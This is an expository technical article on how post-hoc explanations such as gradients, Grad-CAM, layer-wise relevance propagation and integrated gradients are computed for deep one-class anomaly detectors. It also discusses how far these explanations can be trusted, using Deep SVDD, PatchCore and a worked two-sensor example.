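# Post-hoc explanations for deep one-class anomaly detectors: how they are produced and how far they can be trusted

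## What does a deep one-class detector compute, and what is there to explain?

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ considerably from what is normal. Banks use it to catch fraud, network operators to catch intruders, hospitals to find signs of disease, and manufacturers to find faulty parts. A *one-class detector* is an anomaly detection model trained wholly or mainly on normal examples. It gives each new input an *anomaly score*, which measures how much the input differs from those examples, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. A deep one-class detector uses a neural network to compute the features in which it measures this difference. The score comes without a reason, but someone still has to decide whether to scrap the part or freeze the account. Researchers therefore add *post-hoc explanations*, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate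 procedure computes after training.

A factory that makes screws might have thousands of photographs of good screws and perhaps a dozen of bad ones. An ordinary classifier needs many examples of each class. A dozen bad screws cannot show every way a screw can be defective, and the next fault may be one that nobody at the factory has seen. The factory therefore has to fit a model using only images of non-defective parts, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2022) call the cold-start problem in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*.

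A one-class detector for screws does not need examples of bad ones. It builds a description of good screws and treats departures from that description as suspect. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define anomalies as inputs for which p(x), the probability density of normal data, is no higher than some small value τ. This works only if normal data are concentrated in a small region of the space of possible inputs, while anomalies may lie anywhere outside it.

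### Deep SVDD

Much of the later work on deep one-class detection descends from Deep Support Vector Data Description, or Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced. An older method, plain SVDD, draws the smallest sphere that encloses most of the normal data in a fixed feature space. Deep SVDD learns the feature space as well. Write φ(x; W) for the *feature map*, a neural network with weights W that turns an input x into a vector, and c for a fixed point in the space of those vectors. Given n normal training examples, training looks for the weights that minimise

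(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance of the training examples from the centre. The second adds up the squared weights of every layer l and keeps them small, with λ setting how much that matters. After training, the anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖²

Training uses no anomalies, so nothing in this objective pushes them away. To map thousands of different photographs of good screws to nearly the same point, the network has to learn what they have in common. The hope is that a photograph of a screw lacking some of those common features will then be mapped to a different point.

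A network that ignores its input and always outputs the centre c achieves a distance of zero on every example, normal or anomalous, so it cannot detect anomalies. Ruff and colleagues call this outcome "hypersphere collapse" and show mathematically which designs permit it. The network can map every input to one point if training can move the centre, if the layers contain bias terms (constants added regardless of the input), or if the activation functions level off at a non-zero value, since such a unit can imitate a bias term. To prevent this, they fix c at the mean of the untrained network's outputs on some training data, and leave out bias terms and bounded activations.

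The score still needs a threshold, and the choice depends on the consequences of errors. A fraud team that can investigate a limited number of alarms a day will set it differently from a clinic that must not miss a disease. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026), which applies Deep SVDD to radar signals, sets the threshold using a second training set and a chosen false-alarm rate. Because thresholds vary, researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, explain it as the probability that an anomalous example scores higher than a normal one, which is 50% for a detector that cannot tell them apart.

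By that measure, the original Deep SVDD performed unevenly. In each test, it was trained on one class of a ten-class image collection, treated as "normal", and the other nine classes served as anomalies. On handwritten digits, the AUROC ranged from 88.5% to 99.7%, depending on which digit was normal. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it ranged from 75.9% for ships down to 50.8% for birds, which is barely above chance. Even an accurate explanation of the bird detector's score would therefore explain something close to noise.

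The basic method is still in use. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) fits a sphere to each of several known classes of normal data. For each sphere, it takes the input's squared distance from the centre and subtracts the squared radius. The lowest of these values is the anomaly score, and a positive score means that the input lies outside all the spheres.

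### Adding examples of the abnormal

Deep SVDD makes no use of the dozen bad screws that the factory does have. The *hypersphere classifier*, which *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) introduced, is a variant that does. Let yᵢ be 0 for a normal training example and 1 for an anomalous one. In the form that Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, give, the loss is

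(1/n) Σᵢ { (1 − yᵢ) · h(φ(xᵢ) − c) − yᵢ · log(1 − exp(−h(φ(xᵢ) − c))) }

where h(a) = √(‖a‖² + 1) − 1. The function h, known as the pseudo-Huber loss, is a softened distance. It grows like the square near the centre and roughly in a straight line further out, so that a few extreme examples do not dominate.

For a normal example, only the first part of the loss counts, and it pulls the example towards the centre as before. For an anomaly, only the logarithm counts. The penalty is about 2.35 for an anomaly almost on the centre, at h = 0.1, but only about 0.05 at h = 3, so training barely pushes it any further. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, derive the loss from the one used by ordinary two-class classifiers, by interpreting exp(−h) as the probability that an input is normal. This makes the normal region a ball, whereas an ordinary classifier divides the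 feature space with a flat boundary. The formula reduces to the main term of Deep SVDD when h is replaced by squared distance and the training set contains no anomalies.

Because a dozen anomalies is not many, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a substitute that takes almost no effort to obtain. Their method, *outlier exposure*, uses a large set of unrelated data in place of anomalies during training. They worked mainly with networks that already sorted inputs into classes, and added a second loss term for the outliers. The networks could then also detect kinds of anomalies that were not in the training data. For example, a house-number classifier trained with everyday photographs as outliers could later detect letters from street signs and emojis.

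Outlier exposure greatly improved one-class detection on photographs. In the 2022 comparison by Liznerski and colleagues, Deep SVDD averaged 64.8% AUROC on CIFAR-10, and the hypersphere classifier with outlier exposure averaged 95.9%. An ordinary two-class classifier trained with the same outliers reached 96.1%, so it seems to matter little whether the normal region is a ball once there are enough outliers.

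Using random photographs as outliers helps much less in factory inspection, where the standard test is MVTec-AD. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 15 product categories, each with a training set of defect-free images and a test set that mixes defect-free and defective items. The benchmark also supplies a pixel-level outline of each defect, which makes it popular for judging heatmaps. Random photographs teach a network little about defects such as scratches on a screw, and the hypersphere classifier that used them as outliers scored only about 70% on MVTec-AD, while the best contemporary method scored about 99%.

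Training outliers also affect which images the detector scores as abnormal. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the single most helpful and the single most harmful training outlier for each CIFAR-10 class. The hypersphere classifier averaged 77.7% with the most helpful outliers and 43.3%, which is below chance, with the most harmful. So two detectors trained on the same normal images can disagree about a new image, and the cause may be a training outlier unrelated to the normal images or the new one. An explanation that refers only to the normal data could miss this cause.

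### Other ways to measure distance from normal

Explanation methods often have to work for both one-class detectors and several related types of detector. Density detectors estimate how probable an input is under the normal data and flag improbable inputs. Reconstruction detectors, typically autoencoders, compress an input, reconstruct it, and use the reconstruction error as the score, on the assumption that a network trained only on good screws will reconstruct a defective one poorly.

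Nearest-neighbour detectors keep normal examples in memory and measure how far a new input is from the closest of them. PatchCore, the method of Roth and colleagues, is the best-known case for industrial images. It runs each image through a network that other researchers have already trained on everyday photographs, and it collects a feature vector for every small patch. The vectors from the defect-free training images form a *memory bank*. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the core of the scoring rule:

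s(x) = max over patches p of x { min over stored patches m of ‖p − m‖ }

Each patch is scored by its distance to the nearest stored patch, and the image's score is the largest of these distances, so one anomalous patch is enough to give the whole image a high score. The full bank would be unwieldy, so PatchCore keeps a subset that still covers the space well. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) puts the full bank at about 200,000 vectors for a typical category of 200 to 300 images. The version in that paper also averages over the nine nearest stored patches, so that one odd entry in the bank matters less.

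No family of detectors is best at every task. In the tests that Ruff and colleagues ran for their review, a deep one-class detector reached 99.6% on MVTec-AD's bottles but 52.4% on its wire grids, and a simple density estimator beat it on wood. All these detectors depend on the features they work with, because they judge how far an input is from normal in a particular feature space. *Exploring the Importance of Pretrained Feature Extractors for Unsupervised Anomaly* (Heckler, 2023) shows that PatchCore's anomaly maps for one photograph of a defective screw vary greatly with the network, and the layer of the network, that supplies the features.

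### Why a flag is harder to explain than a label

An explanation of why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" can point to the whiskers and ears that count towards "cat" and against "dog". When an anomaly detector flags a broken screw, there is no class of broken screws with features of its own to point to, because, as *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes, anomalies need not resemble one another. "Anomalous" only means "unlike normal", so any explanation of the flag has to compare the screw with something normal, and there are many normal screws to choose from.

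An input can also differ from normal data in more than one way. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya et al., 2024) illustrates this with coloured handwritten digits, where the normal data are red digits of any kind and the digit one in any colour. A green seven is anomalous, but it would be normal if it were red, or if it lost its horizontal bar and became the digit one. Both changes explain why the seven is anomalous, so an explanation that mentioned only the bar would be incomplete.

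The way the score is calculated also makes it hard to explain. A squared distance sums the squared deviations along every direction of the feature space and does not show which directions contributed, so two screws with unrelated faults can receive the same score. The directions have no predefined meaning because the network learns them during training. The mapping from pixels to features is also highly non-linear, as Liznerski and colleagues stress in their 2020 paper, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the other pixels.

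Post-hoc methods answer in two main forms. An *attribution* divides the anomaly score among the input features, giving each one a share of the responsibility. For an image the features are pixels, and the shares appear as a heatmap with the most responsible regions in the brightest colours. A *counterfactual example* is an altered version of the flagged input that the detector scores as normal, ideally with as little change as possible. For the green seven, a heatmap can light up the horizontal bar, whereas a pair of counterfactuals can show a red seven and a green one. (Some detectors, PatchCore among them, produce a map of their own as part of computing the score.)

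### Three questions of trust

Suppose an inspector receives a flagged screw with a heatmap that highlights the thread. Deciding whether to trust the heatmap involves three questions, which can have different answers.

*A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) observes that the definition of an anomaly may differ between the people who use a detector, the detector itself and the explanation method. For example, a bank wants to catch people who obtain money or goods by unethical means. Its detector might respond only to unusually high payments and payments from new places, and the explanation might be that the payment took place at midnight. The flagged payment may still be a real fraud even when all three definitions differ.

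One question is whether the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it picks out what the detector's score depends on. The midnight explanation is unfaithful because the detector responds to amounts and places.

Another question is whether the detector relies on the right evidence. A detector can classify inputs correctly using irrelevant features, which researchers call the Clever Hans effect, and a good AUROC does not rule this out. Ruff and colleagues tested a density estimator, a deep one-class detector and an autoencoder on digits with two inverted vertical stripes. All three separated the altered digits from the ordinary ones perfectly. But the heatmaps suggested that the density estimator responded to the stripes and to parts of the digit, while the one-class detector responded mostly to vertical edges. The detectors would therefore probably not perform equally well on other kinds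 of damage.

Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse. A common test compares a heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the defect, and a good match makes the heatmap *plausible*. But a plausible heatmap can be unfaithful if the detector's score actually depended on the background. A heatmap that misses the scratch may be faithful to a bad detector, in which case it is more valuable than the plausible one because it gives the factory a reason to fix the detector.

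Finding out whether the explanation helps the person who reviews the flag takes experiments with reviewers, because analysis of the detector alone can't show it. An inspector may have spotted the scratch already, or may accept a false alarm more readily because the heatmap looks convincing. Li and colleagues leave this question to research on human–computer interaction.

### A detector small enough to work by hand

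Even without images or neural networks, the question of what caused a flag can be hard to answer. Two sensors watch the same machine. In normal operation each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Call their readings x₁ and x₂. The detector first *whitens* them, which means that it converts them into new coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. One way to do so is

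z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√3.8 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√0.2

The first coordinate tracks what the sensors have in common and the second tracks their disagreement. The centre is (0, 0), and the score is the squared distance from it:

s(x₁, x₂) = z₁² + z₂² = (x₁² − 1.8·x₁·x₂ + x₂²)/0.19

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, one of the oldest anomaly scores. If normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution, about 1.1% of them will score above a threshold of 9.

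Now the sensors report (0, 2). The score is 4/0.19, or 21.05, and the detector flags the reading. Which sensor is to blame?

Either sensor could be blamed for the anomaly in the reading (0, 2). Sensor 1 is exactly at its average, and setting sensor 2 back to 0 reduces the score to 0, which suggests that sensor 2 is at fault. But a value of 2 is not unusual for sensor 2. The reading (2, 2) scores only 4.21 and is not flagged, so one could equally say that sensor 1 failed to rise when it should have. The whitened coordinates don't identify one sensor either, because 20 of the 21.05 points come from z₂, the disagreement between the two.

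This detector has a linear feature map. Each of its two coordinates is a weighted sum of two readings and has an obvious meaning, and the whole model can be written on one line. A deep detector passes thousands of pixels through non-linear layers into coordinates that nobody has named, which makes it even harder to determine how much each input contributed to the anomaly score.

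## How is an anomaly score traced back to pixels or features?

A deep detector computes its score by passing an input forward through the layers of a network. One family of attribution methods starts from the score and works back through the layers to assign a number to every pixel or sensor reading. These methods need access to the network's weights, but they are fast because they need only a single backward pass, whereas methods that treat the detector as a black box have to run it on many altered copies of the input.

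### The gradient of the score

The simplest backward method computes the *gradient*, the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each input. For pixel i, the derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter while all the others stay the same. For Deep SVDD, the chain rule gives

∇s(x) = 2 J(x)ᵀ (φ(x) − c)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. A heatmap then shows the size of each derivative, or its square.

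For the two-sensor detector, the derivatives of the score with respect to sensors 1 and 2 are (2x₁ − 1.8x₂)/0.19 and (2x₂ − 1.8x₁)/0.19. At the flagged reading (0, 2) they are −18.95 and 21.05, so the two sensors look about equally important. Small changes to the reading also have similar effects. Raising sensor 1 by 0.1 reduces the score from 21.05 to 19.21, and lowering sensor 2 by 0.1 instead reduces it to 19.00.

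The gradient correctly shows which small change would lower the score, but an inspector usually wants to know what made the score high. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) object in *Towards Explaining Anomalies* that the gradient explains how the score varies but not its value. Their first example is a score equal to the plain distance from a normal data point. The gradient of a distance has length 1 everywhere, so slightly odd and very odd inputs get equally strong heatmaps.

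Their second example concerns normal data that form several clusters. Suppose the only input is a sensor that normally reads about −3 or +3, and the anomaly score grows smoothly with distance from the nearer cluster. A reading of 0 is anomalous, but the score peaks there, between the clusters, so its gradient is zero and assigns the sensor no importance.

### Grad-CAM on the score and on its negative

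Gradients with respect to single pixels tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) instead uses the gradient at a layer inside the network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each a small grid that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each location. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, adds up the weighted channels and discards negative values. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image to produce a heatmap.

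Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, apply it to a descendant of Deep SVDD. Their detector trains on normal data and a small number of labelled anomalies. It fits an inner sphere around the normal examples and a larger one that the anomalies should stay outside, and makes the gap between them as wide as it can. The score is the squared distance from the centre minus a constant that places the decision boundary in the gap. Writing Aᵏ for the grid of channel k and Z for the number of locations in it, the channel weights and the heatmap are

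ϑₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and L = max(0, Σₖ ϑₖ Aᵏ)

Applying the calculation to the anomaly score s highlights regions that raise the score. Repeating it with −s highlights regions that lower the score, and Yang and colleagues present these regions as evidence of normality.

The maps for s and −s are the positive and negative halves of one signed map, so the second adds less information than it seems to. Replacing s with −s reverses the sign of every weight and therefore of the weighted sum. For example, two channels over two locations, with values (3, 0) and (1, 2) and weights 0.5 and −1, have the weighted sum (0.5, −2). The map for s keeps 0.5 at the first location, and the map for −s keeps 2 at the second. The two maps can never highlight the same location. If a stroke raises the anomaly score through some channels and lowers it through others, the maps show only the net effect.

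The threshold does not affect either map, because subtracting a constant from the score leaves its gradient unchanged. If a factory lowers the threshold to flag more items, the heatmap for each item stays the same.

Yang and colleagues' evidence for the maps is that they look sensible. With the handwritten digit zero as the normal class, the low-scoring images show closed, regular zeros, and the high-scoring ones often resemble the digit one. They conclude that the detector separates the classes by their structure, and that it does well "even from a post-hoc explainability standpoint". But this difference in shape is visible without a heatmap. Testing the maps' faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted strokes produced the score, would take an experiment such as erasing those strokes and measuring the score again.

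Sohn, Li and colleagues made the same kind of argument six years earlier in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). They trained a network to extract features, then fitted a density estimator to them. The chain rule carries the gradient through both parts, so they could compute Grad-CAM maps and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input. On photographs of cats and dogs, and of faces with and without glasses, the maps highlighted dog faces and glasses. Maps for a rival detector, which scored images by how well it could tell whether they had been rotated, sometimes highlighted a person in the background.

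Sohn and colleagues took the first result as a sign that their detector's decisions are intuitive to humans, and the second as a sign that the rival detector may rely on spurious features. Both readings assume that the maps are faithful. A map could also highlight the background because the explanation method fails on that particular network, and a reader can't tell which is the case by looking at the map.

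### Dividing up the score itself

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, tries to divide the score so that the shares add up to it. Each unit in the network receives a share, called its *relevance*, and hands it on to the units that feed it, until all of it reaches the input. The early rules for handing it on were largely heuristic. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived a set of rules from a standard piece of calculus, the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point r:

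f(x) ≈ f(r) + Σᵢ f′ᵢ(r) · (xᵢ − rᵢ)

Here f′ᵢ(r) is the derivative of f with respect to input i, evaluated at r. If r is a *root point*, meaning that f(r) is zero, the sum accounts for all of f(x), and each term can serve as the share of one input. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects buildings, where a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. For the flagged screw, a good root point would be a picture of the same screw with the fault repaired.

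Finding such a picture for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. *Deep Taylor decomposition* avoids the search by expanding one small piece of the network at a time. Each unit is a simple function of the units below it, so its root point can be calculated with a formula. That formula then becomes a rule for passing relevance down.

The rules divide up the anomaly score, so the score must have a meaningful zero as well as rank inputs by how anomalous they are. In 2018, Kauffmann and colleagues developed explanations for the one-class SVM, an older detector that compares an input with stored training examples called support vectors. Its raw output measures similarity and shrinks towards zero far from the data, so a bad anomaly and a much worse one both get a value near zero. They used the negative logarithm of this output, which keeps growing with distance.

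Kauffmann and colleagues also required a proper measure of outlierness to grow at the same rate in every direction, which would rule out the two-sensor detector. Far from the centre, its score is 0.53 times the squared length of the reading if the sensors move together, and 10 times if they move apart. They argue that a covariance learned from data "overrides the natural metric of input space", but a detector for two sensors that are supposed to agree must do this to score disagreement higher than joint movement. Their later work explains a detector that whitens its features in the same way, so in practice the rules are used more widely than the definition allows.

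### Rewriting a detector as three layers

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) rewrites three kinds of detector in a common three-layer form so that one backward procedure can explain them all. The first layer extracts features, the second measures distances to one or more templates of normality, and the third pools the distances into a single score. Some detectors skip one of these layers.

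| Detector | Features | Template | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | none (raw pixels) | every training example | soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | none (raw pixels) | its own reconstruction of the input | none |
| Deep one-class detector | network layers, then whitening | the origin of the feature space | none |

The rewriting leaves the detector's ranking of inputs intact. A kernel density estimator, for instance, places a small bump of probability on every training example xⱼ and adds the bumps up. With Gaussian bumps, the density at x is proportional to Σⱼ exp(−β‖x − xⱼ‖²), where β sets how narrow they are. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by β gives

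s(x) = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(−β‖x − xⱼ‖²)

This is a *soft minimum* of the squared distances. It is close to the smallest squared distance when one training example is much nearer than the rest, and it changes smoothly when a different example becomes the nearest. The conversion drops a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking but does change the total that the explanation divides up.

For the factory photographs of MVTec-AD, Kauffmann and colleagues' 2020 study used a different deep detector from Deep SVDD. They took a standard image classifier, removed its final classification layer and whitened the 4,096 features below it. The anomaly score is the squared length of the whitened vector, so this is the two-sensor detector applied to features from a deep network.

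### The rule for each layer

**Soft minimum.** Let the distances be h₁, h₂ and so on, and let R be the relevance of the pooled score, which at the top of the network is the score itself. Distance j receives

Rⱼ = R · exp(−βhⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−βhₖ)

The formula's root point is the list of distances with the pooled score subtracted from each. Subtracting a fixed amount from every distance lowers the soft minimum by that amount, so the score at the root point is zero. For squared distances of 4, 5 and 9 with β = 1, the soft minimum is 3.68, and the three training examples get 73%, 27% and 0.5% of it. Kauffmann and colleagues, who use the same rule in a 2024 paper, call this a "min-take-most" redistribution. Giving the whole score to the nearest example would be simpler, but a tiny change to the image could then make another example the nearest and abruptly change the heatmap.

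**Squared distance.** Next, the relevance of each distance goes to the individual coordinates. The natural root point is the template u itself, where the distance is zero. The slope is also zero there, since a squared distance has its minimum at the template, so the first-order terms of the expansion vanish and the second-order terms have to do the work:

Rᵢ = R · (xᵢ − uᵢ)² / ‖x − u‖²

A pixel that differs from the template three times as much as its neighbour does gets nine times the relevance. When there are several templates, a pixel's total relevance is the sum of the relevance it gets from each one.

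For a density estimator or an autoencoder working on raw pixels, the procedure ends here. Under this rule, an autoencoder's heatmap is its squared reconstruction error at each pixel, which users could compute without any theory of relevance. The rule also solves the problem of the sensor between two clusters. The reading of 0 has a positive score, and because there is only one sensor, that sensor receives the full score.

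**Linear whitening.** In the deep detector, the coordinates in the distance are whitened features, and their relevance has further to travel. Each whitened feature is a weighted sum zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ of the features aⱼ below it, and it arrives with relevance zₖ². The rule divides this in proportion to what each feature contributed to the sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · zₖ²

The square complicates the derivation because squaring a sum produces products of pairs of features, which can't be credited to a single feature. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore split zₖ² into thin slices, each of which is zero until |zₖ| passes some level and then rises linearly. Each slice then has a root point somewhere on the line between the origin and the input, and moving along that line changes every feature in proportion to its value. Each feature gets the same share of every slice, and therefore the same share of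 the total.

**ReLU layers.** Most layers of the network compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. For these, the rule has a setting γ that favours positive contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ · aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a unit with relevance 1 whose two inputs contribute 2 and −1. At γ = 0 the inputs receive 2 and −1. At γ = 1 they receive 1.33 and −0.33, and as γ grows they approach 1 and 0. Larger values give smoother heatmaps, partly by hiding evidence that counted against the anomaly.

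### Why the centre has to be the origin

The whitening and ReLU rules distribute relevance in proportion to activity, so a feature with a value of zero neither receives relevance nor passes it on. This is not a problem as long as the centre of normality is the origin, because a feature at zero is then perfectly normal and has no relevance to pass on.

If the centre instead lies at 2 along some feature and the flagged input has a value of 0 there, the distance rule assigns that feature a relevance of 4 because it is absent when it should be present. The rule for the layer below would then have to divide by the feature's weighted sum, which is zero. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore require the centre to be at the origin before relevance can be passed below the distance layer. Unmodified Deep SVDD does not meet this requirement, since its fixed centre generally lies elsewhere. One could subtract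 the centre in a final step, but part of the score would then come from the subtracted constants and could not be attributed to any pixel.

### What the rules conserve, and what they approximate

Every rule above divides a unit's relevance into shares that add up to the whole. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the finished heatmap, unlike a raw gradient, sums to the anomaly score. This makes the shares easy to read. For example, if a scratch receives 15 out of a score of 20, it accounts for three quarters of the score.

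A heatmap can satisfy conservation and still be wrong, though. Montavon and colleagues point out that one could spread the score evenly over all pixels, or assign all of it to the first pixel, and either heatmap would sum to the score and contain no negative values. A heatmap therefore has to be justified by the rules that produced it, and those rules depend on several approximations.

Relevance can be passed down a layer only if each unit's relevance is its activation times a constant. This factor depends on the input, but Kauffmann and colleagues argue that it depends on so many other activations that any one of them hardly matters. In the soft minimum, they drop a correction term that vanishes only when β is very large. For the autoencoder, they treat the reconstruction as fixed, although changing a pixel also changes it. The heatmap therefore leaves out any pixel that caused a reconstruction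 error in another part of the image.

A more basic objection is that the root points may lie where the first-order expansion doesn't hold. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear function in each. The expansion is only guaranteed to be exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) tested this on a small, random three-layer network with 1,000 random inputs. Under the rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points met even a necessary condition for lying in the same region as the input. In the same test, 13.9% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so moving to them explained none of that output.

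The network was tiny and untrained, so it is enough for a counterexample but gives little indication of how large the error is in a real detector. The paper's theoretical results apply more widely. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the recursive procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root. If the root points can move with the input, they can be chosen to justify any heatmap. LRP's derivation from Taylor's theorem is often given as a reason to trust it, but these results greatly weaken that argument. The rules might still work well, but tests would have to show that.

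In 2018, Kauffmann and colleagues ran one such test on one-class SVMs trained on 30,000 small patches of CIFAR-10 photographs. They ranked the inputs of each patch by relevance and removed them one at a time, most relevant first. Blacking out a pixel could make an image more anomalous, so they removed an input by deleting its difference from every support vector. For every version of the detector they tried, the score fell faster in the order given by deep Taylor decomposition than in the order given by the gradient. This is decent evidence for the soft-minimum and squared-distance rules, although the test deletes the same differences that those rules divide up. It doesn't test the rules for whitening and ReLU layers, because a one-class SVM on raw patches has neither.

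### The two sensors, worked backwards

The two-sensor detector consists of a whitening layer and a squared distance from the origin, so the rules apply to it directly. At the reading (0, 2), the distance layer gives z₁ a relevance of 1.05 and z₂, the sensors' disagreement, a relevance of 20. The whitening rule then divides each relevance between the sensors in proportion to reading times weight. Sensor 1 reads 0, so it contributes nothing to z₁ or z₂ and receives no relevance. Sensor 2 receives 1.05 + 20 = 21.05, the entire score.

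The gradient had the two sensors almost level, and relevance propagation blames only the second. The two methods are nevertheless close relatives. Substituting the weights into the whitening rule and simplifying gives

Rⱼ = xⱼ · ½ ∂s/∂xⱼ

which is each reading multiplied by half its gradient. For sensor 1 this is 0 × (−9.47), and for sensor 2 it is 2 × 10.53. (The half is there because a squared distance grows with the square of the reading, and without it the shares would add up to twice the score.) The only thing that separates the verdict (0, 21.05) from the verdict (−18.95, 21.05) is multiplication by the readings, and one of the readings is zero.

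Other rules from the same framework give different results. Montavon and colleagues also derive one that uses the nearest root point and ignores the readings, dividing relevance in proportion to the squared weights. In this detector each coordinate weights the two sensors equally apart from sign, so both sensors get 10.53. The result also depends on how the detector is written. Another valid whitening, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ − 0.9x₁)/√0.19, gives exactly the same score for every reading, but the squared-weight rule then assigns 9.42 to sensor 1 and 11.63 to sensor 2. The reading-times-weight rule gives the same answer for both versions.

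Sixt and Landgraf find no principled way to choose among the rules. They quote a 2019 guide to LRP that advises users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This is a sensible way to choose a plausible explanation, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is faithful.

Sensor 1 receives zero relevance because the rule compares each reading with the origin, which here is the average reading, and sensor 1 has not moved from its average. This baseline comes from the formula and was not chosen explicitly. Under this rule, a sensor stuck at its average never receives any relevance, however far the other one moves. If the real fault is that sensor 1 failed to rise, the rule assigns all the relevance to the working sensor.

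A comparison with stored normal examples, by contrast, can assign relevance to inputs that are zero. In a 2018 experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a one-class SVM on neutral online comments, with each word recorded as present (1) or absent (0), and then explained why comments containing personal attacks were anomalous. Some of the relevance went to words missing from those comments, such as "the", "to" and "and", because the squared-distance rule assigns relevance to inputs that differ from the neutral comments.

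The zero point can also be an arbitrary result of the units used. If both sensors are recalibrated to read 10 higher and the detector is adjusted to match, the flagged reading becomes (10, 12) and the score is still 21.05. But multiplying each sensor's reading by half its gradient now gives −94.7 for sensor 1 and 126.3 for sensor 2, with the remaining −10.5 assigned to constants inside the detector. Sensor 1 was irrelevant before and now appears to be strong evidence of normality, although the machine has not changed. Subtracting the average from each reading first would restore the original attributions, but it requires stating that the average is the baseline.

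Images have no such obvious zero. Montavon and colleagues coded black as −0.5 and white as 1.5 in their digit experiments, which makes zero a dark grey. In the common coding from −1 to 1, zero is a mid-grey. If the plain rule is applied down to the pixel layer, pixels with a value of zero get no relevance, regardless of how the network used them. Montavon and colleagues therefore derived a separate rule for that layer, which compares each pixel with its darkest possible value where its weight is positive and its brightest where its weight is negative. Pixels at zero can then receive relevance because the formula has a different baseline built in.

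## How does the choice of a "normal" reference change the explanation?

Relevance propagation has its baselines built into its rules, but integrated gradients and Shapley values, two of the most widely used attribution methods, require the user to choose a baseline to compare the flagged input with. For a one-class detector, the obvious baseline is a normal input, but different normal inputs can lead the same method to attribute the anomaly to different sensors.

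### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from a baseline b to the flagged input x. Each feature's share is the distance that the feature moves, multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x, b) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline b to 1 at the flagged input x. The shares add up to s(x) − s(b), the difference between the two inputs' scores. A feature with the same value in both inputs gets a share of zero.

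In the two-sensor detector, the gradient changes at a constant rate along any line, so its average between two readings is its value at the midpoint. Between the average reading (0, 0) and the flagged reading (0, 2), the midpoint is (0, 1), where the gradient is −9.47 for sensor 1 and 10.53 for sensor 2. Multiplying these by the change in each sensor, 0 and 2, gives shares of (0, 21.05), the same as under relevance propagation.

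The baseline could instead be (1.8, 2), since the correlation of 0.9 makes 1.8 the best prediction of sensor 1 when sensor 2 reads 2. This baseline scores 4, below the threshold of 9, so the detector classifies it as normal. The midpoint is now (0.9, 2), where the gradient for sensor 1 is again −9.47. From the baseline to the reading, sensor 1 changes by −1.8 and sensor 2 does not change, so the shares are (17.05, 0). All the blame has moved to sensor 1, although the detector, the reading and the formula are the same.

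Both answers are correct. The one from the first baseline explains why the machine is not in its average state, and the one from the second explains why sensor 1 fails to match sensor 2. A mechanic who suspects that sensor 1 is stuck needs the second explanation.

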